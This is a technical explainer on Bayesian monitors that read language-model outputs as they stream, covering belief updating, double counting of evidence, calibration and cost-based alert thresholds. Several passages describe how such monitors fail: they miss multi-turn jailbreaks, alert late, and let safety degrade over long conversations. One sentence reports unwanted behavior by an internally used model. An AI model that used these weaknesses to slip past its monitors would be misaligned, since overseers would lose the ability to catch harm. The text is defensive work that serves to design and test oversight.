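# Bayesian rules for monitoring language model outputs as they are produced, and how to set the alert threshold

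## What an online monitor sees and what it has to decide

An online monitor is a program that reads a language model's output as the model produces it, keeps a running estimate of whether something has gone wrong, and raises an alert when the estimate passes a preset level. In a Bayesian monitor, the estimate is a probability that the monitor updates with each new piece of evidence. Operators run monitors like this on chat assistants, and researchers have tried them on long mathematical reasoning and on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools or writing code. Many of these monitors are not explicitly Bayesian, but they have to make the same decision.

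Suppose a user asks where a certain woman, a private individual, works, and the assistant finds her on a public staff page. A few turns later the user asks when that office closes, then where the nearest car park is, and then whether she belongs to a local running club. People often ask each of these questions for ordinary reasons, so a filter that checks one turn at a time will pass them all. Together, though, a stranger could use the answers to work out where she will be on a given evening. After every turn the monitor either alerts or stays silent, and either choice can be a mistake, because the user may be a stranger tracking her or an old friend planning a surprise.

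Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call the pattern in this invented chat conversational risk accumulation. A session belongs to their class if it violates a policy as a whole, every turn scores below the threshold of a turn-by-turn filter, and some score that takes the history into account crosses its own threshold. The last condition somewhat favors history-based scoring, since it excludes by definition the sessions that no scorer can catch. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a version from a live product, in which a request that looks ordinary by itself means something else after earlier signs of distress. Lowering the threshold for single turns would not help much here, because it would also flag people who ask when an office closes for ordinary reasons.

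Models also become less likely to refuse harmful requests as a conversation gets longer. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models against a simulated user who kept pressing one of two harmful requests. The share of safe replies fell from 85 to 100% at the first reply to 38 to 61% at the sixth and 15 to 44% at the fifty-first. The exact figures deserve little weight because the study used only two requests and one classifier supplied every label, but the share fell for every pairing of model and request. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards can also become less reliable as an exchange grows.

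### The parts of a monitor

An online monitor receives a model's output as a sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one by one), reasoning steps, or whole replies. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic setup, in which a separate component turns the output so far into a score at each step, such as a classifier's probability that the conversation is safe. The score stands in for the hidden state the operator cares about, which is whether the conversation has actually turned harmful. A panel of experts could judge that, but no service can have a panel review every reply.

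The belief is the probability that the hidden state is bad, given all the scores so far. It starts at the base rate, the share of all conversations that go bad. In the chat about the woman, the first question would hardly change it, but by the fifth it might reach 20%, even though no single turn looked alarming. The monitor raises an alert when the belief reaches the alert threshold. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of rule for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. After each turn, the monitor estimates the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak, and it alerts the first time the estimate reaches the threshold.

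Their neural network produces this probability directly, without an explicit updating rule. Schirmer and colleagues keep no separate belief and compare only the latest score with a fixed threshold. Such a monitor still takes earlier text into account, because the classifier processes the whole conversation each time it produces a score. So only tests can show what a Bayesian layer adds to a good scorer.

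Systems respond to alerts in different ways. The streaming content monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) cuts off the output once it has counted a set number of harmful tokens. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a chain of two classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first used less computation and passed about a tenth of the traffic to a more accurate second one. More false alarms are acceptable from the first classifier because its flags lead to a second check, never directly to a refusal. Human review is slower and more intrusive. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read flagged accounts or conversations in context and then ban, escalate or dismiss. The consequences of a false alarm therefore range from a little extra computation to a stranger reading someone's private chat,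 and the right threshold depends on which consequence follows.

### Judging unfinished text

According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), most deployed guardrails inspect a prompt or response only after it is complete. Li and colleagues point out that the operator must then either show text immediately, so that users see any harmful output before it is withdrawn, or hold the text back for checking, which makes every user wait. An online rule avoids this choice but has several drawbacks.

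An online monitor has to judge a response without seeing the text that comes later. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) makes this a formal requirement by limiting the monitor at each point to the observations so far and whatever its builders fitted beforehand. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes both blocks on sensitive but benign content and missed jailbreaks to the missing context. Li and colleagues argue that classifiers trained on complete texts judge partial responses badly and tend to stop harmful output late.

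An online rule can also be wrong each time it checks the output. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alert in a harmless forty-turn chat is about 33%. The chance is usually lower in practice, because errors cluster when the same odd topic triggers the same scorer repeatedly, but it still grows with the length of the chat. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, add that nobody knows in advance how many steps an agent will take. The operator therefore cannot split an error allowance evenly among the steps.

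The usual measures of a classifier also ignore timing. The most common is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, show how badly it can mislead, using responses in which a model repeats itself in a loop until its token allowance runs out. Every such response hits the limit, so a rule that checks only for the limit has an almost perfect AUROC, but it fires too late to stop the loop. Real monitors had a milder form of the same problem. On one open model, Apertus, AUROC stayed above 0.96 whichever layer of the network the monitor read, but the share of the last 256 tokens before the loop that it flagged varied sevenfold between layers. Loops are an extreme case, because they can be identified by length alone, and AUROC may well be less misleading for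 harmful content. Still, a high AUROC on finished text is weak evidence that a monitor will alert in time.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 10,000 conversations pass through a monitor and 100 of them turn harmful. The counts below are invented. Each conversation counts once, even if the monitor fires in it more than once.

| Conversations | Alert | No alert | Total | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
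| Turned harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 | 3 turns |
| Stayed harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 | – |
| All | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 | – |

The 198 alerts on harmless conversations are false alarms, so the false-alarm rate is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. The 20 harmful conversations without an alert are missed detections, and the detection rate (also called power or recall) is 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 out of 278, or 29%. It is this low despite the 2% false-alarm rate because there are 99 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones.

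Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the bad state to the alert. The median of 3 turns covers only the 80 conversations that the monitor caught. A monitor that misses the difficult cases can therefore look fast, so delay means little without the detection rate. Papers also define delay differently. Schirmer and colleagues measure the fraction of the whole output produced before a correct alert, because their labels record only whether a sequence was safe, not where it went wrong. Li and colleagues report that their monitor needs to see 18% of a response on average, and De Negri and colleagues object that this figure does not show whether the harm had already begun.

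An alert before the bad state begins is harder to classify. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which watches a stream of quality scores for a change, counts any alert before the change as a false alarm and an alert within 33 turns after it as a detection. De Negri and colleagues count an alert before a loop begins as an early warning, the best possible outcome. The first convention makes sense if the stream is stationary until the change, because an earlier alert is then luck. The second makes sense if the failure builds up, because there may then be early signs to detect. De Negri and colleagues found that the median first alert came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop on Apertus and Llama, but after it on Mistral. They also compare each monitor with alerts fired at random under the same false-alarm limit, which is a sensible guard against crediting a monitor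 for luck.

### Where the scores come from

Guard classifiers are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard appears in many experiments, and the probability it assigns to the label "safe" can serve as the score. Verifier models rate progress toward a correct result. Sadhuka and colleagues list two types. Judge models write out a rating after each step, and process-reward models predict whether each step is correct.

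Probes are small classifiers that add very little computation because they read activations, the internal numbers that the monitored model computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that they cut computing costs more than 10,000-fold compared with a language-model classifier. It also reports that probes trained only on short prompts did badly on long ones, which is a problem for monitoring long conversations. The probes in that paper read users' prompts, while those of Cunningham and colleagues follow the reply as it streams and average over a window of tokens so that a single odd token cannot raise a flag. Finally, token probabilities show how confident the model was in its own words and require almost no extra computation.

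Token probabilities are clearly a weaker signal. When Schirmer and colleagues monitored Mistral-7B on mathematics problems and allowed false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, a process-reward model caught over 90% of the wrong ones and token probabilities caught about half. De Negri and colleagues, who studied a quite different failure, found that no untrained rule based on the text or on the model's confidence warned much more often than random alerts. The scorer also has to suit the task, because no updating rule can recover information missing from the scores. In Schirmer and colleagues' harmful-content tests, monitoring with Llama Guard scores detected less than 80% of unsafe red-team conversations, whereas a scorer trained on the same dataset came close to 100% on new examples from it.

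### The level at which something goes wrong

A hidden state can begin at a single token, as a loop does. For harmful content, however, *SentGuard* (2026) argues that single tokens carry too little meaning and whole responses arrive too late, so it checks each sentence as the model completes it. In mathematical reasoning, the natural unit is the step. Song and colleagues update their belief about 17 to 44 times over an average solution, depending on the model and problem set. Their hidden state is whether the final answer will be right, not whether the current step contains an error, because a solution can recover from an error.

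Hu and colleagues attach the hidden state to the conversation, and Sadhuka and colleagues attach it to an agent's whole task, which either ends in a correct result or does not. The state can also span several conversations. OpenAI now has a model write short notes on earlier safety-relevant context, so that warning signs from one chat are not missed when judging a later one. The largest unit is the whole service. OpenAI reports that during monitored internal use of a model built for very long autonomous work, it saw unwanted behavior that its evaluations had missed and paused all access to the model.

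A monitor's scores and the hidden states it infers can apply to different units of text. The probes of Cunningham and colleagues score every token, but they learn from labels that cover a whole exchange between user and assistant. It is therefore important to specify the unit for any rate. A false-alarm rate of 1% per conversation is tolerable for many purposes, but 1% per token would interrupt nearly every long reply.

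### What theory and evidence have to settle

The monitor needs a rule for updating the probability that a conversation is bad after each new score, and a threshold for alerting. Bayes' rule gives the update, provided that someone can supply a base rate and describe how scores behave in good and bad conversations. The threshold depends on how serious false alarms and missed detections are, and on how much harm could occur if the monitor waits another turn. If nobody trusts the base rate, labelled past data can be used to set a threshold that keeps false alarms under a limit.

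Several kinds of evidence show how well online monitoring works. Offline tests replay recorded outputs with known labels and check whether the monitor's probability estimates match them. Other studies feed the same scores to different alarm rules and compare false alarms, detections and delay. Audits apply a threshold chosen on one dataset to another and check whether its error rate stays the same. Reports from live systems cover real traffic, which no benchmark does, but they rely mostly on the operator's own account, and nobody knows the true labels of most conversations that the monitor let pass.

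## How the probability of a hidden state is updated after each turn

After each turn, the standard rule for updating the probability first accounts for the chance that the conversation's hidden state has changed, then for the new score. This rule is the forward filter of a hidden Markov model, which describes an unseen state that can change at random from step to step and produces something observable at each one. Song and colleagues apply this filter with two states to mathematical reasoning, and the same arithmetic works for a chat that may turn harmful.

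The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current state, and that each score depends only on the state at that turn, not on earlier scores. The second assumption is often badly wrong for language model monitors, and it causes most of the problems described below.

### Predict, then correct

Let b be the belief after the previous turn and h the onset rate. Let r be the recovery rate, the probability that a bad state turns good again between one turn and the next. A conversation that is bad now was either bad already and did not recover, or good until a moment ago. The predicted belief p adds up the two probabilities:

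> p = (1 − r) × b + h × (1 − b)

The monitor then corrects this prediction with the new score. Bayes' rule weights each state by the probability of seeing that score in it, and divides by the total so that the two probabilities sum to one:

> new belief = p × P(score | bad) ÷ [p × P(score | bad) + (1 − p) × P(score | good)]

Odds make this simpler. The odds of a bad state are p ÷ (1 − p), and the total cancels out of them, which leaves one multiplication:

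> new odds = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × likelihood ratio

In logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum:

> new log-odds = log [p ÷ (1 − p)] + log (likelihood ratio)

A score adds a positive number if it is more probable in the bad state, a negative number if it is more probable in the good state, and zero if it is equally probable in both. Song and colleagues use this form to compare kinds of evidence. They keep the filter the same and swap the scores that go into it, so any difference in the results comes from the terms in the sum.

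The right recovery rate, r, depends on how the operator defines the hidden state. If the state is "this conversation has turned harmful at some point", r is zero by definition. If it is "the reasoning is currently off track", recovery is possible because a solution can get back on track. With a recovery rate of 10% and an onset rate of 1%, a 93% probability that the reasoning is off track drops to 84% before the next score arrives.

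The prediction step also covers turns without a score. *Deep Recurrent Hidden Markov Learning Framework for Multi-Stage Advanced Persistent Threat Prediction* (2026), a paper on network intrusions, handles missed alerts by applying the transition rates once for each missing step. In a chat monitor with an onset rate of 1% per turn and no recovery, five turns without a score raise the probability of the hidden state from zero to 4.9%.

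Prediction can greatly change the probability of a hidden state, even when the readings do not favor that state over another. Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, describe a car that is on a dry road, on ice or off the road, with a sensor that cannot tell the last two apart. After a dry reading and an icy one, the probability that the car has left the road is 10%. After another icy reading, it is 13/22, or 59%. It rises because a car on ice is likely to slide off the road, and because an icy reading rules out a return to a dry road. Since they know this model exactly, they can also work out in advance which readings should trigger an alarm. For an alarm level of 25% and at most three readings, the monitor only has to check for two icy readings in a row, without computing probabilities while the car is moving.

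### Five turns of a conversation

In this invented example, the onset rate is 1% per turn, there is no recovery, and the probability of the bad state starts at 0. A classifier flags 80% of bad turns and 5% of good ones, so the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 5 = 16 for a flag and 20 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.21 for no flag.

| Turn | Classifier | Predicted belief | Predicted odds | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New belief |
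|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | silent | 1.0% | 0.010 | 0.21 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 2 | flag | 1.2% | 0.012 | 16 | 0.196 | 16.4% |
| 3 | silent | 17.2% | 0.208 | 0.21 | 0.044 | 4.2% |
| 4 | flag | 5.2% | 0.054 | 16 | 0.870 | 46.5% |
| 5 | flag | 47.0% | 0.888 | 16 | 14.2 | 93.4% |

The first flag raises the probability only to 16%, because the conversation was almost certainly fine one turn earlier and has had little chance to go wrong since. The absence of a flag at turn 3 then reverses most of that increase. A flag adds 2.77 to the natural log of the odds and a turn without one subtracts 1.56, so one unflagged turn cancels a little more than half of a flag. Whether 47%, or even 93%, is high enough for an alert depends on how bad a false alert is compared with a missed problem, which the next section covers.

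The order of the scores matters too. The same three flags and two silences in reverse order would leave the belief at 67%. Recent evidence has more weight because a conversation can turn bad after an early silence, so that silence tells us less about the current state.

### When the hidden state never changes

Some hidden states do not begin partway through. A user may have arrived with a harmful plan, or an attacker may have controlled an account from its first message. Onset and recovery rates are then both zero, the predicted belief equals the previous one, and the filter reduces to a running sum:

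> log-odds after t turns = log-odds of the base rate + sum of the t log-likelihood ratios

With a base rate of 1%, the five scores in the table raise the probability of the hidden state to 65%, whatever their order. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test uses the same sum of log-likelihood ratios. *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports that Alan Turing independently developed and used an equivalent method in the 1940s.

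A longer conversation usually reveals the hidden state, because in this example an average bad turn adds 1.9 to the log-odds and an average good turn subtracts 1.3. But this is not guaranteed. Kiefer and Sistla (2016), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, study a monitor that must decide which of two known hidden Markov models produced a single sequence. If the two models are distinguishable, the error falls exponentially with the number of observations, so guaranteeing an error below 0.01% takes about twice as many observations as guaranteeing one below 1%. Some pairs of models, however, produce different outputs and still cannot be distinguished from one sequence of any length, because each new observation adds too little information.

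The running sum works poorly when the state can change. Suppose a conversation produces no flags for twenty turns and then turns harmful. With a base rate of 1%, the sum is by then so far below zero that it takes thirteen flags in a row to raise the belief above 50%. Under the filter with an onset rate of 1%, the belief never falls much below 0.3%, and two flags in a row raise it to 78%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

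The last step in the table, from 47% to 93%, is correct only if the fifth flag is new evidence. If the classifier rereads the whole transcript at every turn, whatever triggered it at turn 4 is still there at turn 5 and will probably trigger it again, whether or not the user has asked for anything worse. If the repeat is certain, the fifth flag has the same probability in both states, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief should stay at 47%, but a monitor that still multiplies the odds by 16 will report 93%.

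*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines many indicators to judge whether AI systems are conscious, illustrates the mistake with newspapers. A second copy of the same newspaper adds no evidence. Two newspapers that rely on the same wire report provide more evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but less than two newspapers with their own reporters.

A formula in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) covers the cases between independent reports and exact copies. In the paper's model, a source is right or wrong about the hidden state, and each of its reports repeats its judgment with occasional random errors. If each report is right with probability q, and c is the correlation between the correctness of two reports, both are right with probability q² + c × q(1 − q) and both are wrong with probability (1 − q)² + c × q(1 − q). For example, a single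 report that is right 80% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 4. Two such reports that agree have a combined ratio of 16 if they are independent, 6 if the correlation is one half, and 4 if one is a copy of the other. The second report therefore multiplies the odds by 4, 1.5 or 1, so even a moderate correlation removes most of its value.

The error grows with every update. Song and colleagues compute each score from a longer stretch of the same solution, and they acknowledge that this makes their filter misspecified. A single likelihood ratio of 1.2 provides almost no evidence, but over thirty updates it multiplies to 237. Missed detections cause the opposite error. A classifier that fails to recognize a pattern at turn 10 will probably also miss it at turns 11 to 20, and the filter counts those misses as ten more pieces of evidence that nothing is wrong.

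### Ways to avoid double counting

The simplest remedy is to score only the newest turn. Old text can then no longer cause repeated flags, but the scorer loses the context that made the question about the car park suspicious. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) measures the effect on a set of multi-turn conversations called TomGibbs, where a conversation counts as flagged if the detector flags any turn. With only the current user turn as input, the detector flagged 51% of harmless conversations and missed 6% of harmful ones. With the user's earlier messages included, it flagged 22% and missed 4%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of as few as 82 harmless conversations, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. An operator could also give the classifier the whole transcript and have it score only what the newest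 turn adds. This might keep the context without counting old text again, if the classifier can separate what the newest turn adds from what came before.

Another remedy keeps the context but calculates the likelihood ratio from the probability of the new score in each state, given the previous score. Suppose the turn after a flag is also flagged 95% of the time in a bad conversation and 60% of the time in a good one. The fifth flag then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, and the belief ends at 58%. A turn without a flag is stronger evidence of a good state when it follows a flag (a ratio of 0.125) than it is elsewhere (0.21), because another flag was the more likely outcome.

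Ebihara and colleagues extend this to longer dependence with a neural network, for the case where the hidden state never changes. They train a classifier on short overlapping windows of the sequence. To measure the evidence a new item adds, they subtract the classifier's log-odds for the window without the item from its log-odds for the same window with it. If the item is a copy of the one before, the difference should be zero. The sum of these differences is the log-likelihood ratio of the whole sequence if each item depends only on the few items before it. They tested the method on video, where neighboring frames look very similar, and report higher accuracy from fewer frames than several other early classifiers. According to *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), later work found that normalization inside a transformer version of the method can stop the log-ratio from growing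 as evidence accumulates.

Joint modeling needs more data because it has more to estimate, and *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* assumes independence partly to avoid overfitting. The same trade-off arises within a single step when a monitor has two kinds of score. Song and colleagues test one version that multiplies the likelihood of a numerical score by the likelihood of a text marker, such as a phrase of self-correction, as if the two were independent. They also test a version that estimates the probability of each combination directly. With ten score ranges and eight markers, this second version has to estimate 80 probabilities per state instead of 18, and many combinations will be rare.

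A third option is to train a network to output the belief directly, without using likelihoods. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this with a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from turn to turn. At each turn the network receives only an encoding of the new message, and a learned gate sets how much of the old list to keep and how much to replace. This loosely corresponds to the prediction and correction steps in the filter. A final classifier also receives the new message directly, so that earlier turns do not mask a single blatant request. Because the network is trained on whole sequences, it can learn that a repeated signal adds little information.

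However, the output of such a network may not reflect the right base rate. About 20% of the DeepContext training conversations are malicious. If only 1% are malicious in use, an operator has to multiply the odds by about 0.04, which turns an output of 80% into 14%. This correction assumes that the output was well calibrated on the training data, which is doubtful because Albrethsen and colleagues train with focal loss. Focal loss reduces the weight of examples the network already classifies well. When the true probability is 90%, the loss they state, on its own, is lowest at an output of about 69%. The output therefore needs recalibration on labeled data before anyone treats it as a probability. The monitor should also compare it with a threshold directly, because passing it through the filter as a new score would count the whole history again at every turn.

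Recalibration can also help the filter. Song and colleagues describe fitting a curve on held-out data that maps the filter's belief to the observed frequency. If only 60% of the conversations that the filter rates at 93% turn out bad, the curve replaces 93% with 60%. A strictly increasing curve doesn't change the ranking of conversations, so it cannot improve AUROC. To correct fully for double counting, the curve would probably also have to depend on the turn number, because the excess confidence grows with the number of turns.

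### Estimating the likelihoods and the transition rates

If people have labeled individual turns as good or bad, estimating the likelihoods is mostly counting. The shares of bad and good turns that were flagged give the likelihood ratios. The number of good turns is especially important because the false-flag rate is small and is the denominator of a flag's likelihood ratio. Suppose the 5% false-flag rate in the example came from five flags on 100 good turns. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 1.6% to 11.3%, so the likelihood ratio of a flag could be anywhere from 7 to 50. The belief after the fifth turn could then be anywhere from 63% to almost 100%.

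For scores on a continuous scale, Song and colleagues divide the scale into ranges, count how often scores fall into each one, and add a small constant to every count. Without the constant, a range that contained no scores from good turns would have an infinite likelihood ratio, and a single score in that range would push the belief to 100%. If there is no recovery, the belief would stay at 100% permanently.

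Many classifiers output a probability of harm, which can't be used directly as the likelihood because it already includes the base rate of harm in the training data. Dividing the output's odds by the base rate's odds removes the base rate and gives a likelihood ratio. The last term in the formula of Ebihara and colleagues does this. For example, an output of 30% has odds of 0.43. If half the training examples were harmful, the likelihood ratio is 0.43 and the output is evidence of a good state, but if only 1% were harmful, the ratio is 42 and the same output is strong evidence of a bad state. This correction works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Speech recognition has long combined neural networks with hidden Markov models, and *On quantifying the quality of acoustic models in hybrid DNN-HMM ASR* lists the same two requirements for that combination: accurate probabilities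 for each state, and independence between steps once the state is known.

The onset rate is the number of turns at which a good conversation turned bad, divided by the number of turns at which it could have. The recovery rate is the number of turns at which a bad conversation turned good, divided by the number at which it could have. Without labels for turns, an operator can still check an assumed onset rate against the base rate for whole conversations. With no recovery, an onset rate of 1% per turn means that 9.6% of ten-turn conversations go bad, which seems far too many for a general chat service, while a rate of 0.1% gives 1.0%. If only the onset rate is changed to 0.1%, the belief after the five turns in the table is 58% instead of 93%.

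### When the labels are too coarse

Labels for individual turns are expensive, so most datasets have one label per conversation or solution. Song and colleagues give every step the label of the final answer by default. In a chat that turns harmful partway through, this method also labels the harmless opening as bad, which weakens the evidence from the classifier. Suppose harmful conversations last ten turns and only the last four are actually bad. The classifier from the example flags 80% of those four and 5% of the other six, so it flags 35% of the turns labeled bad. The likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 16 to 7. The absence of a flag loses even more of its value as evidence, because its ratio rises from 0.21 to 0.68, which is almost no evidence. With these ratios, the belief in the five-turn example would end at 83%.

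Such labels also never change within a conversation, so they contain no information about onset, and the transition rates have to come from another source. Strictly speaking, a fixed outcome such as the final answer fits the filter without transitions. Song and colleagues still add transitions, which reduce the weight of old evidence and so may partly offset the double counting.

The filter's two states also may not match the outcome exactly, so Song and colleagues describe a further step that weights each state by how often it leads to success. In a monitor for failures, suppose 70% of solutions in the bad state and 10% of those in the good state end in a wrong answer. If the probability of the bad state is 93%, the probability of a wrong answer is then 66%.

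The Baum–Welch algorithm can estimate the likelihoods without labels for each turn. It starts from a guess and calculates, for every turn, the probability that the state was bad given the whole recorded conversation. It then recounts the flags, using these probabilities as fractional labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Later turns can be used this way for fitting, but an alert can use only the turns so far. The result depends on the starting guess, and the two states may not correspond to "harmful" and "harmless". They could instead separate long conversations from short ones. The algorithm also doesn't identify which state is the bad one. Song and colleagues' version starts from the final labels, keeps the transition rates fixed, and treats the state with more correct final answers as the good one.

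A dataset's labels can also be clear but mark something other than the hidden state being monitored. Hu and colleagues note that some jailbreak datasets label every attempt as a jailbreak, while others label only the successful ones. A conversation in which the user attempts a jailbreak and the model refuses is therefore labeled bad in the first kind of dataset and good in the second. Likelihoods estimated from a mixture of the two don't properly describe either state.

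*ProbGuard* (2026) estimates the risk of an unfinished reply without final labels. The model writes several endings for the reply, a safety judge marks each one as safe or unsafe, and the share of unsafe endings is the risk estimate. Song and colleagues use the same idea with mathematics problems to check their belief estimates. The method takes a lot of computation, and even with twenty endings, the standard error is 11 percentage points when the true risk is 50%. Applying it to a whole conversation would also require simulating the user.

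### A range of beliefs from uncertain rates

Onsets are rare, so even good labels leave the onset rate uncertain. An interval hidden Markov model replaces each transition rate with a lower and an upper bound. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest risk that any model within the bounds would give, which its monitor acts on. If the true model lies within the bounds, the monitor can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it. The paper also calculates the lowest risk, and the difference between the two shows how much the uncertain rates matter for that sequence of observations.

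When the onset and recovery rates are known only within bounds, a monitor with two states can find the highest and lowest possible beliefs by running the ordinary filter twice. As long as the two rates add up to less than 1, a higher onset rate raises the belief and a higher recovery rate lowers it. The highest belief comes from the highest onset rate and the lowest recovery rate, and the lowest belief from the reverse. If the onset rate in the example is between 0.1% and 1% and the recovery rate is between 0 and 10%, the belief after the fifth turn is between 51% and 93%. With more states, it is harder to tell which combination of rates gives the highest or lowest belief. Skurka and colleagues turn the search into a decision problem in which each choice picks a rate within its bounds, and they show that checking a threshold takes polynomial time.

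They learn the bounds from recorded sequences of states, starting with a very wide interval and moving both ends toward the observed frequency. Suppose the interval for the onset rate starts at 1% to 99% and has the weight of ten observations. After 50 good turns with one onset, it runs from 1.8% to 18%. After 1,000 good turns with ten onsets, it runs from 1.0% to 2.0%. These are not confidence intervals. A true rate of 1% is compatible with one onset in 50 turns, but it lies outside the 1.8% to 18% interval. The bounds are guaranteed to reach the true rate only as the amount of data goes to infinity. With finite data, an estimate that is too high leads to extra alarms, while a lower bound that is too high matters only to someone who uses the low end of the range.

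Skurka and colleagues tested the method on simulated aircraft and robots and on a board game, where they could calculate the correct risk. In one robot simulation, a monitor that used a single estimate for each rate underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. Most of the underestimates were small, but they became large in a model the researchers built with dangerous regions that the training data rarely reached. A monitor for rare harms also has to work where training data is sparse.

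When the researchers hid some of the game's variables from the learning algorithm, the interval monitor also underestimated the risk for some sequences, though for fewer than the ordinary monitor did. Its bounds allow for uncertain transition rates between the model's states, but they cannot make up for states that the model leaves out, and a model that reduces a whole conversation to "good" or "bad" leaves out a great deal.

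## How costs, base rates and delay set the alert threshold

A monitor that has to decide once, with no chance to wait for more evidence, should alert when silence has the higher expected cost. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm, C_miss the cost of a missed detection, and b the belief. An alert is false with probability 1 − b, so its expected cost is C_FA × (1 − b). Silence misses a bad conversation with probability b, so its expected cost is C_miss × b. The two are equal when the belief is at

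> alert threshold = C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_miss)

and silence costs more at any higher belief. Only the ratio of the costs matters. If a false alarm costs four times as much as a missed detection, the threshold is 80%, an example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021). Monitors for serious harm usually face the opposite ratio and need much lower thresholds.

In the five-turn example from the previous section, the belief at each turn was 0.2%, 16%, 4%, 47% and 93%. If a missed detection costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 5% and the alert comes at turn 2. If it costs four times as much, the threshold is 20% and the alert comes at turn 4. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50% and the alert comes at turn 5.

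The formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, which is rarely true. Reviewing a correct alert takes time, and the alert may come too late to prevent all the harm. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) gives each of the four outcomes its own cost. C_FA then becomes the extra cost of alerting on a good conversation, and C_miss becomes the cost that an alert avoids in a bad one. Suppose a review costs 1 and an undetected bad conversation costs 20. If the reviewer can prevent all the harm, an alert saves a net 19 and the threshold is 5%. If half the harm has already happened, the alert saves a net 9 and the threshold rises to 10%. A late alert should therefore need somewhat stronger evidence than an early one.

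### Why the belief has to be accurate

The rule assumes that one in five conversations assigned a 20% probability of being bad is actually bad. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out that the cost-based threshold is optimal only if the probabilities are calibrated. If they aren't, the operator has to recalibrate them or tune the threshold on data.

An overconfident monitor can alert at a much lower true probability than its threshold suggests. Suppose 1% of conversations are bad and the monitor counts every piece of evidence twice, as a filter does when its classifier rereads old text. When this monitor reports 50%, the true probability is only 9%. An operator who considers both errors equally bad would set the threshold at 50%, but would be alerting as if a missed detection were ten times as bad as a false alarm.

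Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, examines models that choose among options and give a probability for each. Software either acts on the model's choice or sends the case to a person. If a wrong action costs as much as ten reviews, the software should act only when the model is more than 90% sure. Underconfidence can also make this rule unreliable. Brom cites a test on synthetic data in which one of these models was so underconfident that, when errors had unequal costs, its probabilities could be a worse guide than its top answer alone. The standard correction is temperature scaling, which uses a single factor to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. Brom reports that this correction can fail at extreme probabilities, where the threshold falls when the cost ratio is extreme. This matters for monitors of rare, severe harm because their cost ratios are also extreme.

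Network security teams face a similar decision when they escalate or close alerts. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) set the cost of a missed attack at ten times that of a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.1%. They report that applying this threshold to calibrated probabilities cut the cost of errors by orders of magnitude in simulation. However, the comparison rules used raw probabilities with thresholds of 50% and 70%, so much of the gain may come from the lower threshold rather than from calibration. The experiment does not separate the two effects. The paper also adds a safety rule that escalates any alert between 45% and 55%, which changes nothing here because the 9.1% threshold already escalates those alerts.

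### What a low base rate does

The threshold on the belief depends only on costs, but the base rate determines how much evidence a conversation needs to reach it. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (2021) writes the same rule as a threshold on the likelihood ratio:

> required likelihood ratio = (C_FA ÷ C_miss) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

Suppose a missed detection is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. With a base rate of 1%, the evidence must be at least 5.2 times as probable in a bad conversation as in a good one to justify an alert. A single flag from the example's classifier is enough, because its ratio is 16. With a base rate of 0.1%, one flag is not enough, because the required ratio rises to 53.

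The operator can use a rule from *Classifier Calibration* to correct the threshold, instead of the output, of a classifier trained on equal numbers of good and bad conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is bad in use and the two errors cost the same, the threshold rises from 50% to 99.9%. With the 19-to-1 cost ratio, it rises to 98.1%. At thresholds this high, a small calibration error can easily change whether the monitor alerts.

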